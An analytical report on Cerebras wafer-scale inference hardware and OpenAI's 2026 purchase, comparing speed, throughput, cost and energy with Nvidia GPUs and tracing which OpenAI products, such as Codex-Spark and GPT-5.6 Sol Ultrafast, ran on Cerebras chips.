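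The CS-4, which Cerebras (2026) announced in August, doesn't reduce the number of wafers a large model needs. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that its processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same number of transistors and cores and the same 44 gigabytes of memory as the WSE-3. Cerebras feeds it twice as much power and runs it at about twice the clock speed. This doubles the memory bandwidth to about 43,000 terabytes per second per wafer, or 129,600 for the three wafers in each system, according to the specifications in StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. Together, the faster clock and higher bandwidth should nearly double the speed for each user.

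Nvidia's memory is getting faster as well. Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as having 2,000 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU, down from 2,625 times for the older pair.

### Serving many users at once

An operator usually collects requests from many users into a batch, so that the GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. This gives work to arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so throughput rises steeply while each user waits only slightly longer. Davies and colleagues give an extreme example, again for 128 chips and a 70-billion-parameter model with a short context. When they lowered each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, the system produced nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

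Batching makes tokens cheap to generate on GPUs, but it requires enough memory to hold many key-value caches. It also works less well with long contexts, because users can share the model's weights but the processor has to read a separate cache for each of them. As the caches grow, the shared weights make up a smaller part of the data it reads.

When the wafer serves several users, the region for layer 1 can start on one user's token while the region for layer 2 works on another's. Lie compares this to a pipeline in which every stage is busy and every user still gets full speed. This uses bandwidth that a single user would leave idle, so the wafer's high speed doesn't have to mean low throughput.

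But a full pipeline requires at least as many requests in progress as there are stages, and each request needs a cache that must fit in memory alongside the weights. Four wafers have 36 gigabytes left after storing the 140-gigabyte model. Larger models need more wafers and have more stages to fill, which Xie and colleagues argue undermines the design's purpose of serving only a few users very quickly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls OpenAI's order a validation of the wafer for "high-throughput serving". The order is better evidence for low latency, which both companies advertised. GPUs have the advantage when memory limits how many people a machine can serve.

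### Mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks, called "experts", and a small component selects a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has one trillion weights but uses only 50 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, the processor has to read 50 gigabytes per token instead of 1,000, so the limit that bandwidth places on a single user's generation speed rises twentyfold.

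GPUs benefit from this at least as much as wafers do. Each token requires reading only some of the experts, but all 1,000 gigabytes of the model must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. That would take 23 wafers but only four Blackwell Ultra packages. The saving also shrinks in a large batch, because different users' tokens need different experts and the processor ends up reading most of them.

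Cerebras keeps each expert whole on a single wafer. If an expert were split across several wafers, they would have to exchange data in the middle of a layer, and the links between them are too slow for that. On the CS-4, a message takes about 3 microseconds through the network switches or 2 over a direct link, compared with 5 on the CS-3. Xie and colleagues note that some competitors now quote delays in nanoseconds.

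Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per pass of a large model instead of one. A small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those three and supplies the fourth itself, producing four tokens from one reading of the weights. The speedup tends to be larger for predictable text, such as routine code, than for unusual prose.

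Speculative decoding works on any hardware. On a GPU, it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while data arrives from memory. A wafer has less spare arithmetic capacity per byte read, but it can send the guesses through its pipeline one after another, using regions that would be idle when serving a single user. In 2024, Lie listed the technique among the improvements Cerebras was working on, and the company now trains draft models for customers. A published speed may therefore reflect a good draft model as well as fast memory, and a comparison between two machines is only fair if both use the technique or neither does.

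### Splitting prefill and decode between machines

The wafer's huge bandwidth helps little in prefill, where arithmetic is the limit. Its 15.6 petaflops are not much more than the 13.5 that Xie and colleagues list for a single Nvidia B300, although the Nvidia figure is for less precise, 4-bit numbers. In the WaferLLM experiments, the older wafer was up to 606 times faster than a GPU at decode's typical operation but only about 8 times faster at prefill's, where it also used more energy. A GPU could process long prompts more cheaply.

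Disaggregated inference gives the two stages to different machines:

1. A GPU or similar chip reads the prompt and builds the key-value cache.
2. The network copies the cache to the wafers, which already hold the model's weights.
3. The wafers generate the answer, adding to the cache as they go.

The GPUs also need a copy of the weights, so the operator stores the model twice, but the wafers can spend all their time on decode.

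Others divided the work this way before Cerebras did. *LaMoSys3.5D* traces the division to research systems such as Splitwise, which paired two generations of Nvidia GPUs, and DistServe, which split a cluster of identical machines into separate groups for each stage. According to Davies and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek runs its V3 model this way, with ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill. A wafer makes the division more attractive because it differs from a GPU much more than one GPU does from another.

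Cerebras has agreed to combine its systems with Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's Helios racks and, as of December 1, 2026, Nvidia's GPUs. In Nvidia's description, its GB300 racks do the prefill, CS-3 systems do the decode, and its Dynamo software coordinates the two. The companies say this produces more fast tokens per megawatt. That is plausible because the wafers no longer have to stop generating text to process prompts, but the size of the gain depends on how long the prompts are compared with the answers.

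The transfer adds a delay before the first token. A 15.75-gigabyte cache takes about a tenth of a second to enter a single CS-3 at full speed, or less if several wafers each receive the cache for their own layers at the same time. The delay hardly matters when an agent then writes thousands of tokens, but it could cancel much of the benefit for a one-line answer.

Splitting prefill from decode does not ease the wafer's worst problem, which is that the weights and the cache must fit into its SRAM during decode. Splitting each layer of the model between machines would address this. GPUs could keep the cache in their large memory and handle attention, which uses the cache, while the wafers handled the feed-forward part, which contains most of the weights. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras claims to support this on the CS-4. The machines would have to exchange results in every layer for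 every token. With 80 layers and 3 microseconds in each direction, the exchanges alone would take 480 microseconds per token and limit a user to about 2,000 tokens per second. That would still be very fast, but the delay between machines would again determine the speed, as it does when many GPUs share a model.

An operator also has to decide in advance how many machines of each kind to buy, and the best ratio changes. Reasoning models increased the share of decode because they write so much before answering. Agents then reduced the computation needed for prefill, because they often resend the same long text and the machine can reuse its cache. Nvidia replies that operators can move its GPUs to other work when demand shifts. Operators can't do this with the wafers, which are good at little besides fast decode, and OpenAI's take-or-pay contract requires it to pay for them for at least three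 years.

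## What measurements of speed, cost and energy show

In independent tests, Cerebras has run open-weight models faster than any rival service, though usually four to eight times as fast as GPU services, not fifteen. There is much less evidence on cost and energy, and none of it covers OpenAI's own models.

### The test behind "up to 15 times faster"

Cerebras explains the basis for the claim in its prospectus. On April 14, 2026, it timed its own service on five open-weight models and compared the results with GPU speeds published that day by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that host them. The factor of 15 comes from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With a 10,000-token prompt, Cerebras generated 2,457 tokens per second for one user, compared with 164 for the fastest of four large cloud services.

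The "up to" figure applies to only one model, and the advantage was less than eightfold for each of the other four. On OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, Cerebras reached 1,735 tokens per second and the fastest large cloud reached 458, a ratio of 3.8.

Llama 3.3 suits the wafer unusually well because it uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion, so a GPU has much less to fetch. Llama 3.3 also dates from 2024, so cloud companies have little reason to keep tuning their services for it.

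Cerebras's January claim predates the April test and more likely comes from an earlier company post about gpt-oss-120b, in which Cerebras advertised 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud for less than twice the cost. The speed ratio for this model was much lower in April, partly because Cerebras compared itself with the fastest large cloud instead of the median one. GPU services had also improved. In September 2025 Clarifai (2025) advertised 313 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b as a record, and seven months later a large cloud was almost 50% faster.

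The choice of rival can change such a ratio greatly. In May 2025 Cerebras published Artificial Analysis's measurements of how fast other companies ran Llama 4 Maverick, a larger Meta model. The speeds ranged from 54 tokens per second at Microsoft Azure to 794 at SambaNova, which makes its own AI chips. Any system's speed ratio would therefore be almost 15 times higher against Azure than against SambaNova.

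In the April comparison, Cerebras measured its own speed but took its rivals' speeds from another source. It does not seem to have exaggerated its own speed. *Token Arena* (2026), a research benchmark, reports 2,988 tokens per second for Cerebras on gpt-oss-120b with a prompt of the same length, compared with 1,735 in the prospectus. The gap probably comes from differences in method or in how busy the service was, and it is a good reason not to take any single ratio too literally.

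### Tests of public services

The best independent comparison is Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which in autumn 2026 covered 15 services running the same model at its "high" reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis reports how long each service needs to generate the text for a typical task in its test suite, and what the task costs the customer. These are six of the 15:

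| Service | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Seconds to first answer token | Accuracy against a reference service | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 | 2.2 | 92% | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | $0.49 | 6.1 | 99% | 2.2% |
| Groq | 3.7 | $0.32 | 5.2 | 90% | 4.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | $0.35 | 10.5 | 97% | 0.8% |
| Crusoe | 4.9 | $0.12 | 8.8 | 100% | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 11.0 | $0.07 | 20.0 | 100% | 11.9% |

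Cerebras was the fastest service and the most expensive. It was about four times as fast as Azure at roughly twice the cost. Against the median of the other 14 services, it was 7.6 times as fast and cost 2.7 times as much. Cerebras had earlier advertised a better bargain, 16 times the speed for under twice the cost, though the two comparisons measure speed and cost differently. Cerebras was also 95 times as fast as the slowest service, DeepInfra, but that comparison is of little use to a customer because DeepInfra took 86 minutes and failed on almost a third of requests.

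For many customers, Crusoe is the more serious competitor. A Crusoe task takes four minutes longer but costs less than a sixth as much, and none of its requests failed. A programmer waiting for the result might gladly pay the extra 64 cents to save four minutes, but a company processing documents overnight would have no reason to.

The time to the first answer token includes the model's reasoning, so it depends on generation speed as well as how quickly the model starts. When the model reasons less, the wait is shorter and faster generation saves less time. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* listed a wait of 2.39 seconds at the high reasoning setting and 0.71 seconds at the low one.

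The accuracy column may point to a quality problem. The same weights should give equally good answers everywhere, but hosts may round the numbers differently or configure the model badly. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early Artificial Analysis test in which gpt-oss-120b got surprisingly different scores on a mathematics exam depending on the host, even averaged over 32 runs. Cerebras tied for first place on that exam. Its later 92% comes from a broader set of tests that includes using software tools and reading long documents. The measurement is noisy, as Amazon's score of 104% shows, so Cerebras's shortfall may be partly chance. If it is real, repeating failed tasks would use up some of the time saved.

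These results cover one model of moderate size, the only one Artificial Analysis tracked on Cerebras in June. A test on May 6, 2026 used a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens per second, nearly seven times the speed of the next-fastest provider. However, Activant Capital, an investment firm, notes that Artificial Analysis ran this test on a private endpoint, which is closed to the public. Cerebras may have had few or no other users on those machines, while its rivals were serving paying customers. The test is good evidence that the wafers can run a very large model fast, but weaker evidence of the speed a customer would get when the service is busy.

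### Speed for one user, throughput per megawatt and cost per token

A host can make almost any machine faster for each user by putting fewer users on it, but this lowers total throughput and raises the cost per token. Public speed tests can't detect this because they measure only the speed one customer gets.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off in *MeshRT*. They wrote their own software for the CS-3 and compared eight CS-3s with 160 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which together have about the same rated power. The table gives their results for generating text with gpt-oss-120b. The last column assumes that a megawatt of either system costs $8 million a year, which is within the range implied by OpenAI's contract, and that the machines are always busy.

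| System and setting | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second per megawatt | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3, set for speed | 1,647 | 58,305 | 270,000 | $0.94 |
| CS-3, set for throughput | 564 | 158,701 | 735,000 | $0.35 |
| H200, set for throughput | 107 | 137,536 | 674,000 | $0.38 |

At its fastest setting, the CS-3 serves each user 15 times as fast as the GPUs, but it produces 40% as many tokens per megawatt and each token costs 2.5 times as much.

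The middle row is more surprising. The wafers were still five times as fast as the GPUs for each user when set for throughput, and they produced slightly more tokens per megawatt. If this held in commercial use, fast tokens would not have to be expensive, and OpenAI's purchase would look much better. There are several reasons to doubt that the result holds there.

The comparison leaves out prefill, the processing of the prompt, where the GPUs handled about 22 times as many tokens per second. If each request had a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, then at the measured rates the eight wafers would need about 36 milliseconds of machine time per request and the GPUs about 9. The GPUs would therefore serve four times as many requests for similar power. Reusing cached prompts would narrow the gap.

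Using GPUs to process the prompts would avoid this weakness. Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, reports that customers have begun to deploy the combination of GB300 racks and CS-3 systems that Nvidia and Cerebras announced in December. None of these tests covers the combination, and a test of either machine alone is a poor guide to how the two perform together.

He and colleagues also had to calculate part of their result, measuring pieces of the model on two wafers and projecting the speed of all eight. For the GPUs, they measured one small group and assumed that throughput would grow in exact proportion to the number of groups, an assumption that favours the GPUs. The context was only about 4,000 tokens, far fewer than coding agents normally use.

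With the earlier WaferLLM software, the same eight wafers would have produced 2,843 tokens per second in total, one fifty-sixth as many as with the newer software. It is unclear where Cerebras's commercial software falls between the two.

### Newer Nvidia systems and other fast chips

The H200 is an old GPU by 2026 standards. Using the InferenceX benchmark, Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 system had 20 times the throughput of the H100, the H200's close predecessor, at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times the throughput at 120 tokens per second per user. These ratios depend on the model, but a system that narrowly beats the H200 would probably lose clearly to newer GPUs at the speeds most people use.

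Results for gpt-oss-120b support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* lists one B200 at 44,489 tokens per second when each user gets 50 tokens per second and a typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That total probably includes the input, in which case the B200 generates about 4,900 tokens per second. The H200s in the MeshRT comparison generated 860 tokens per second each, at about twice the speed per user. A B200 needs more power than an H200, but far less than six times as much.

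Cerebras doesn't appear in InferenceX, so no public curve compares wafers with current GPUs at every speed. The case for wafers depends on their performance at high speeds. Xie and colleagues expect Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, to give each user of a frontier model about 100 tokens per second in practice and 200 at most. The GPU's higher throughput at 50 tokens per second per user doesn't help a customer who needs 1,000.

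The same analysts estimate that the CS-3 generates 2,000 tokens per second on frontier models and the CS-4 nearly 4,000. These estimates look optimistic, because the CS-3 reached only 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, and *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras post, gives at most 750 for an OpenAI model.

In August Cerebras raised its claim for the CS-4 to "up to 30x" faster than GPUs. According to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*, the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on gpt-oss-120b. If the factor of 30 refers to this model, the GPU service in the comparison generated about 147 tokens per second. The four large clouds in Cerebras's own April chart were faster than that. The CS-4 would be about 18 times as fast as the slowest of them, at 241 tokens per second, and about 10 times as fast as the fastest, at 458.

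Other makers of fast chips are closer rivals on speed. SambaNova and Groq took second and third place in the Artificial Analysis test. Both had lower prices but took more than three times as long per task as Cerebras. Nvidia now sells a newer Groq system, the LPX. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) compares the LPX's 3,431 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 2,100 to 2,500 for the CS-4 on Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is nearly worthless because the Llama model has more than twice as many weights to read for each token. The Cerebras figure also looks like a result from the older CS-3, because Cerebras had already measured 2,457 tokens per second on that machine in April.

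### Energy per token

No public source gives metered electricity use for Cerebras's commercial service. *Token Arena* estimates it from the wafer's rated power of 23 kilowatts, assuming the machine draws 70% of this and that cooling and other overheads add 20%. Dividing the resulting power by the rate at which one user receives tokens gives 6.5 joules per token for gpt-oss-120b. If many users share the wafer, the estimate falls to 0.18 joules per token.

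According to the benchmark, the differences between services are much larger than any plausible error in its energy assumptions. That is hard to accept, because the largest difference for this model is a factor of 6.2, while the assumption about sharing alone changes the Cerebras result by a factor of 36. The calculation also counts only one wafer for the service, but the model needs about 60 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, which is more than one wafer can hold.

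The MeshRT results imply 3.7 joules per token at the fast setting and 1.4 at the efficient one. These estimates are better because the number of simultaneous users is known, though they too rely on rated power. In the WaferLLM experiments, the older wafer was much faster than an A100 GPU but only 1.7 times as energy-efficient.

The CS-4 may not change this much. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras promises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but Xie and colleagues see "at best a slight improvement" because the new machine roughly doubles both speed and power use. Both could be right if Cerebras means throughput at a speed the CS-3 can barely reach. The CS-3 can serve very few users at that speed, so almost any improvement looks huge. OpenAI would then benefit from the tenfold gain only if it sold tokens at such speeds.

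### What OpenAI might pay per token

The prices in these tests are what Cerebras charges the public, and they may be far above or below its costs. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000, excluding the building, electricity, staff and Cerebras's profit. The contract is a better guide to what OpenAI pays. OpenAI buys capacity by the megawatt, so its cost per token depends on how many tokens it gets from each megawatt.

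Xie and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 40 systems, or about a megawatt, to handle 256 requests at once. If one of OpenAI's models needed the same hardware and produced 750 tokens per second for each request, a megawatt would produce 192,000 tokens per second. At $8 million a year for that megawatt, each million tokens would cost OpenAI about $1.30 if the systems always ran at full capacity, and about $5.30 if they ran at a quarter of capacity.

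OpenAI does not publish the size of its commercial models or how many users share each group of wafers, so the true cost could be well outside that range.

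## How OpenAI has used Cerebras chips in its products

OpenAI first put one of its models on Cerebras chips on February 12, 2026, four weeks after it announced the contract, and followed with a much stronger one in August. It made both available to small groups of users. When it offered its fastest mode more widely in the autumn, it used Nvidia's GPUs.

### Codex-Spark, a smaller and faster model

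The February model was for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as "a smaller version of GPT‑5.3‑Codex", OpenAI's main coding model at the time, and gives its speed as more than 1,000 tokens per second. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could try it as a research preview. Pro cost $200 a month, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. Use of Codex-Spark did not count towards a subscriber's normal limits, but OpenAI warned of queues at busy times. OpenAI also let a few companies use the model through its API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

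Users gave up some capability for the speed. Codex-Spark worked only with text and had a context limit of 128,000 tokens. By default it made small edits and did not run tests unless the user asked. OpenAI reported strong results on two software engineering benchmarks, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) describes the model as less powerful than the regular version. The software developer Simon Willison, who had early access, confirms in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that it was significantly faster than OpenAI's other models, and notes that despite its name it was not simply GPT-5.3-Codex on faster hardware.

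Codex-Spark's speed is poor evidence of what the Cerebras chips contribute. The press reported that it was roughly 15 times as fast as its predecessor, but it is also a smaller model, so it has fewer weights to read and would run faster on a GPU too. OpenAI seems to have treated it mainly as a trial. It wanted developers to start experimenting while Cerebras added data-centre capacity and the two companies prepared to run larger models.

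Once the model in the trial generated text this quickly, delays elsewhere in the system became noticeable, so OpenAI rewrote parts of its software. It reports cutting the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%, and the time to the first token by half. OpenAI planned to make the new method of connecting to its servers the default for all its models, so users of models that still ran on GPUs stood to benefit too.

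### GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, the same model on different hardware

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a new flagship model in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. According to the newsletter post *The Sol Also Rises*, OpenAI also promised in the announcement a version running on Cerebras chips at 750 tokens per second, about seven times the speed of Codex's existing fast mode.

OpenAI released that version on August 13 as a limited preview called Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) lists speeds of up to 750 tokens per second and up to 14 times those of Standard processing, which implies that Standard produced about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI already sold a faster option, with up to 2.5 times the Standard speed according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, and Ultrafast was between five and six times as fast as that option.

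OpenAI offered Ultrafast only through the API, to companies it had selected, and its announcement gave no price. On its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI said that capacity was limited and that it would choose customers by how well their work suited the service. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (2026), a guide for programmers published two days after the launch, the mode was not yet available in Codex's command-line tool.

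This time the model should have lost no ability. Cerebras (2026) states in a technical post of August 27 that the model has the same weights, numerical precision, context settings and reasoning settings as on OpenAI's standard service. Er also promises the speed "without any quality compromise". Both statements come from the supplier, but customers with access to both versions could check them by sending the same questions to each. If they are right, the hardware explains the whole difference in speed, and the August preview is much better evidence for Cerebras than Codex-Spark was.

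The preview doesn't show how many customers the machines can serve at that speed, but OpenAI's careful rationing suggests that the number was small.

### The Ultrafast modes on Nvidia's chips

At the end of September OpenAI launched an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran it on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia quickly publicised this in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), which reports speeds up to 8 times that of Astra's Standard mode. The article quotes two OpenAI executives, one of whom, Uday Ruddarraju, says OpenAI used internal models to optimise the software that runs inference on the GPUs.

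Nvidia's post mentions only Astra, but most press reports named GPT-6.1 Sol. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026) reports that Cerebras lost about a fifth of its market value in a week after investors learned that GPT-6.1 Sol's Ultrafast mode used Nvidia GPUs. The reports are probably right about Sol, because OpenAI introduced the Astra and Sol modes together, according to AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026), and the quoted speedup is the same. DoNews' *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版，速度提升8倍* (2026), a machine-written news item, dates the Sol mode's release to October 9, so OpenAI may have announced it in September and released it later.

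| Product | Released in 2026 | Hardware | Advertised speed | Who could use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 12 | Cerebras | Over 1,000 tokens per second | ChatGPT Pro subscribers, a few API partners | Part of a $200 monthly plan |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | August 13 | Cerebras | Up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times Standard | Selected API customers | Not announced |
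| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | End of September | Nvidia | Up to 8 times Standard | All Astra API customers, some ChatGPT subscribers | $500 monthly plan for individuals; API use costs extra |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | September or October | Nvidia, according to press reports | Up to 8 times Standard | API customers, some ChatGPT subscribers | $12 per million input tokens, $60 per million output tokens |

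The speedups in the table, 14 times for Cerebras against 8, are not directly comparable because each is a multiple of a different model's Standard speed, and Standard speeds change. Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, said in August that the company's ordinary inference had become about 60% faster in three months, according to 许's *OpenAI高管预判：Codex与ChatGPT终将“消失”，未来将只留一个“个人AGI”* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If the fast mode's speed stayed the same, a 60% faster baseline would reduce a factor of 14 to 8.75. A figure in tokens per second would have made the comparison easy, but Nvidia's post doesn't give one.

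The Nvidia result is awkward for Cerebras in any case. Xie and colleagues had expected Blackwell GPUs running frontier models to produce at most 200 tokens per second per user. If that limit held, a mode eight times as fast as Standard would put Astra's Standard mode at no more than 25 tokens per second. Either Astra is a slow model or OpenAI got more speed from the GPUs than outside analysts thought possible. In the second case, OpenAI could get part of the speed it bought from Cerebras by using better software on machines it already used.

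### Whether OpenAI is moving away from Cerebras

Altman replied to the speculation in a post on October 2. He called Cerebras "a close partner" and described "a deep engagement pushing on the frontiers of speed", but he did not name a product or explain the choice of Nvidia. As a Cerebras shareholder, OpenAI had a financial reason to calm investors.

Analysts at the bank Citi had a more specific explanation. 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* quotes them as saying that the newest models from leading laboratories start on in-house chips and later move to other companies' clouds, including Cerebras's. They therefore thought it was too early to conclude much from September's launch. OpenAI did not design Nvidia's GPUs, so "in-house" presumably means the hardware a laboratory already uses.

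GPT-5.6 Sol followed this pattern, with almost seven weeks between the first preview and the Cerebras version. Codex-Spark was an exception because it started on Cerebras, but it was a small offshoot of an existing model. The main test is whether Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also move to Cerebras. By early December, more than nine weeks after the September launch, there was no sign that either had. This doesn't refute Citi's analysts, who gave no deadline, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the one precedent in their favour, had moved in less time.

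Investors who feared that OpenAI was leaving also have weak evidence. In November, 新浪财经's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：OpenAI业务* (2026) quoted Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, as saying that business with OpenAI had grown from the second quarter to the third and would grow further. His statement makes a sudden break unlikely, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI uses the machines, because the take-or-pay contract requires OpenAI to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.

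A shortage of Cerebras machines explains the facts at least as well as either theory. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that everyone who uses Astra through the API has access to Ultrafast. It could hardly have offered that on Cerebras hardware in September, when it had been moving the August preview to an application process because capacity was limited. Large models make the shortage worse because each copy takes up many wafers. OpenAI may have put its most widely available fast service on the chips it had most of. It has not confirmed this, and a lower cost per token on GPUs would have led it to the same decision.

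Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Cerebras are combining their systems, which may also make the choice less stark. In February, OpenAI had already mentioned combining GPUs and Cerebras chips for a single job. A future Ultrafast mode could run on both, but OpenAI has not said it plans one.

### What runs on Cerebras in December 2026

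GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast is the most recent OpenAI product known to run on Cerebras chips. It is unclear whether many customers still use it. In its Fast mode documentation, OpenAI directs developers who want more speed to Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, without mentioning GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex-Spark's status is also uncertain, because OpenAI released it as a preview and has since released several stronger models.

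On September 24 TestingCatalog, an account that tracks unreleased software, reported that OpenAI was preparing a $500 subscription with faster agents and might run it on Cerebras chips. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI据报酝酿500美元“Pro Max”套餐*, noted that OpenAI had confirmed none of this. OpenAI launched the plan on September 29. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, reports that OpenAI also made the $200 plan less generous.

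The new plan, Pro 500, is the only one for individuals that includes Astra's Ultrafast mode, according to *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), a guide on a Korean developers' forum. Since that mode ran on Blackwell GPUs, the rumour was wrong about the plan's main attraction. OpenAI could still use Cerebras machines for some of the plan's computing, but there is no evidence that it does.

### How little of the speed has reached ordinary ChatGPT users

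In January 2026, OpenAI presented the purchase as intended for a broad public. Sachin Katti spoke of a foundation "to scale real-time AI to many more people", and the announcement's examples included asking a hard question and creating an image. OpenAI also promised to extend the capacity to different kinds of work.

Eleven months later, the OpenAI products known to run on Cerebras chips have served programmers on an expensive plan and a selected group of businesses. Codex had about 20 million users in August, according to Sottiaux, or roughly 2% of the billion people who used OpenAI's services each week by September. Only some Codex users could have used Codex-Spark. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used Cerebras chips for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

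OpenAI suggested Ultrafast for customer support, voice services and online shops, where businesses pay for the speed and their customers wait less. Some of those customers may have benefited without knowing it. But the preview was small, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many people such services reached.

Ultrafast on Nvidia's chips is also a premium product. According to DoNews, the ChatGPT customers who can use it with GPT-6.1 Sol are Pro 500 subscribers and certain business and education accounts. They can use it in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. AI Watch reported that GPT-6.1 Sol was not available in ordinary chat at any speed at launch.

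In its February announcement, OpenAI described the division of labour between GPUs and Cerebras chips more realistically than it had in January. It said GPUs provide "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage", which would cover everyday requests such as asking for a recipe. On that description, Cerebras chips serve only customers who need extremely low latency. The 60% improvement in ordinary inference that Sottiaux described excludes Ultrafast, so OpenAI has been making its mass-market service faster by other means.

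Cerebras has until the end of 2028 to deliver the 750 megawatts, so it would be premature to call the January promise broken. Sottiaux expects speeds like Ultrafast's to be close to the industry default within one or two years. To offer such speeds by default on Cerebras hardware, OpenAI would need far more machines than it appears to have had in 2026, and a cost per token low enough to serve people who pay little or nothing.

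### Why a whole task speeds up less than the text

An agent does more than write. It also has to read files, run programs, wait for test results and send data over a network, and a faster chip for generating text leaves much of that unchanged. When OpenAI introduced Codex-Spark, it estimated how long a task takes with a simple sum:

task time = output tokens ÷ generation speed + input tokens ÷ reading speed + tool time + network time

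Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent writes 30,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Part of the task | At 50 tokens per second | At 500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 30,000 tokens | 600 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Reading prompts and files | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Running tools and tests | 150 seconds | 150 seconds |
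| Network delays | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Whole task | 800 seconds | 260 seconds |

Generation is ten times as fast, but the programmer gets the result only 3.1 times as fast, after a little over four minutes instead of thirteen. Even a chip that produced text instantly would leave 200 seconds of other work, so the task could be at most four times as fast. If the tests took ten minutes, which is common in large software projects, generating text ten times as fast would shorten the task by less than half.

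Cerebras measured this effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it doesn't describe its results that way. On a sample of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and financial documents, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning, it was 6.9 times as fast. Both speedups are well below the advertised maximum of 14 times.

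If generation became 14 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, the two results imply that generation originally took about 88% of the time on the GDPval tasks and 92% on the exam questions. With Ultrafast, the other steps take almost two-thirds of the time on a GDPval task. Doubling the generation speed from there, as Cerebras's newer CS-4 system might, would cut that time by only about 18%.

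Cerebras's figures probably favor its chips. The company ran the comparison itself, does not say how many tasks it used, and included only tasks on which the two versions did equally well. It also claims that an hour-long task could take just under nine minutes, but that estimate uses the speedup from the exam, where the work is mostly reasoning and writing. With the speedup from the professional tasks, the task would take almost eleven minutes. For a coding agent that spends half its time running tests, it would take more than half an hour. Sottiaux also tied the large gains to tasks that consist only of generating code or text.

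Companies can also speed up the other steps, for instance by running tests in parallel or on better computers. OpenAI set Codex-Spark to skip the tests by default, which saves time but leaves the programmer to find the mistakes.

### Whether people use faster AI more

OpenAI justified the purchase by claiming that people use AI more when it answers faster. Google's search experiment supports that claim but can't show how large the effect is for AI.

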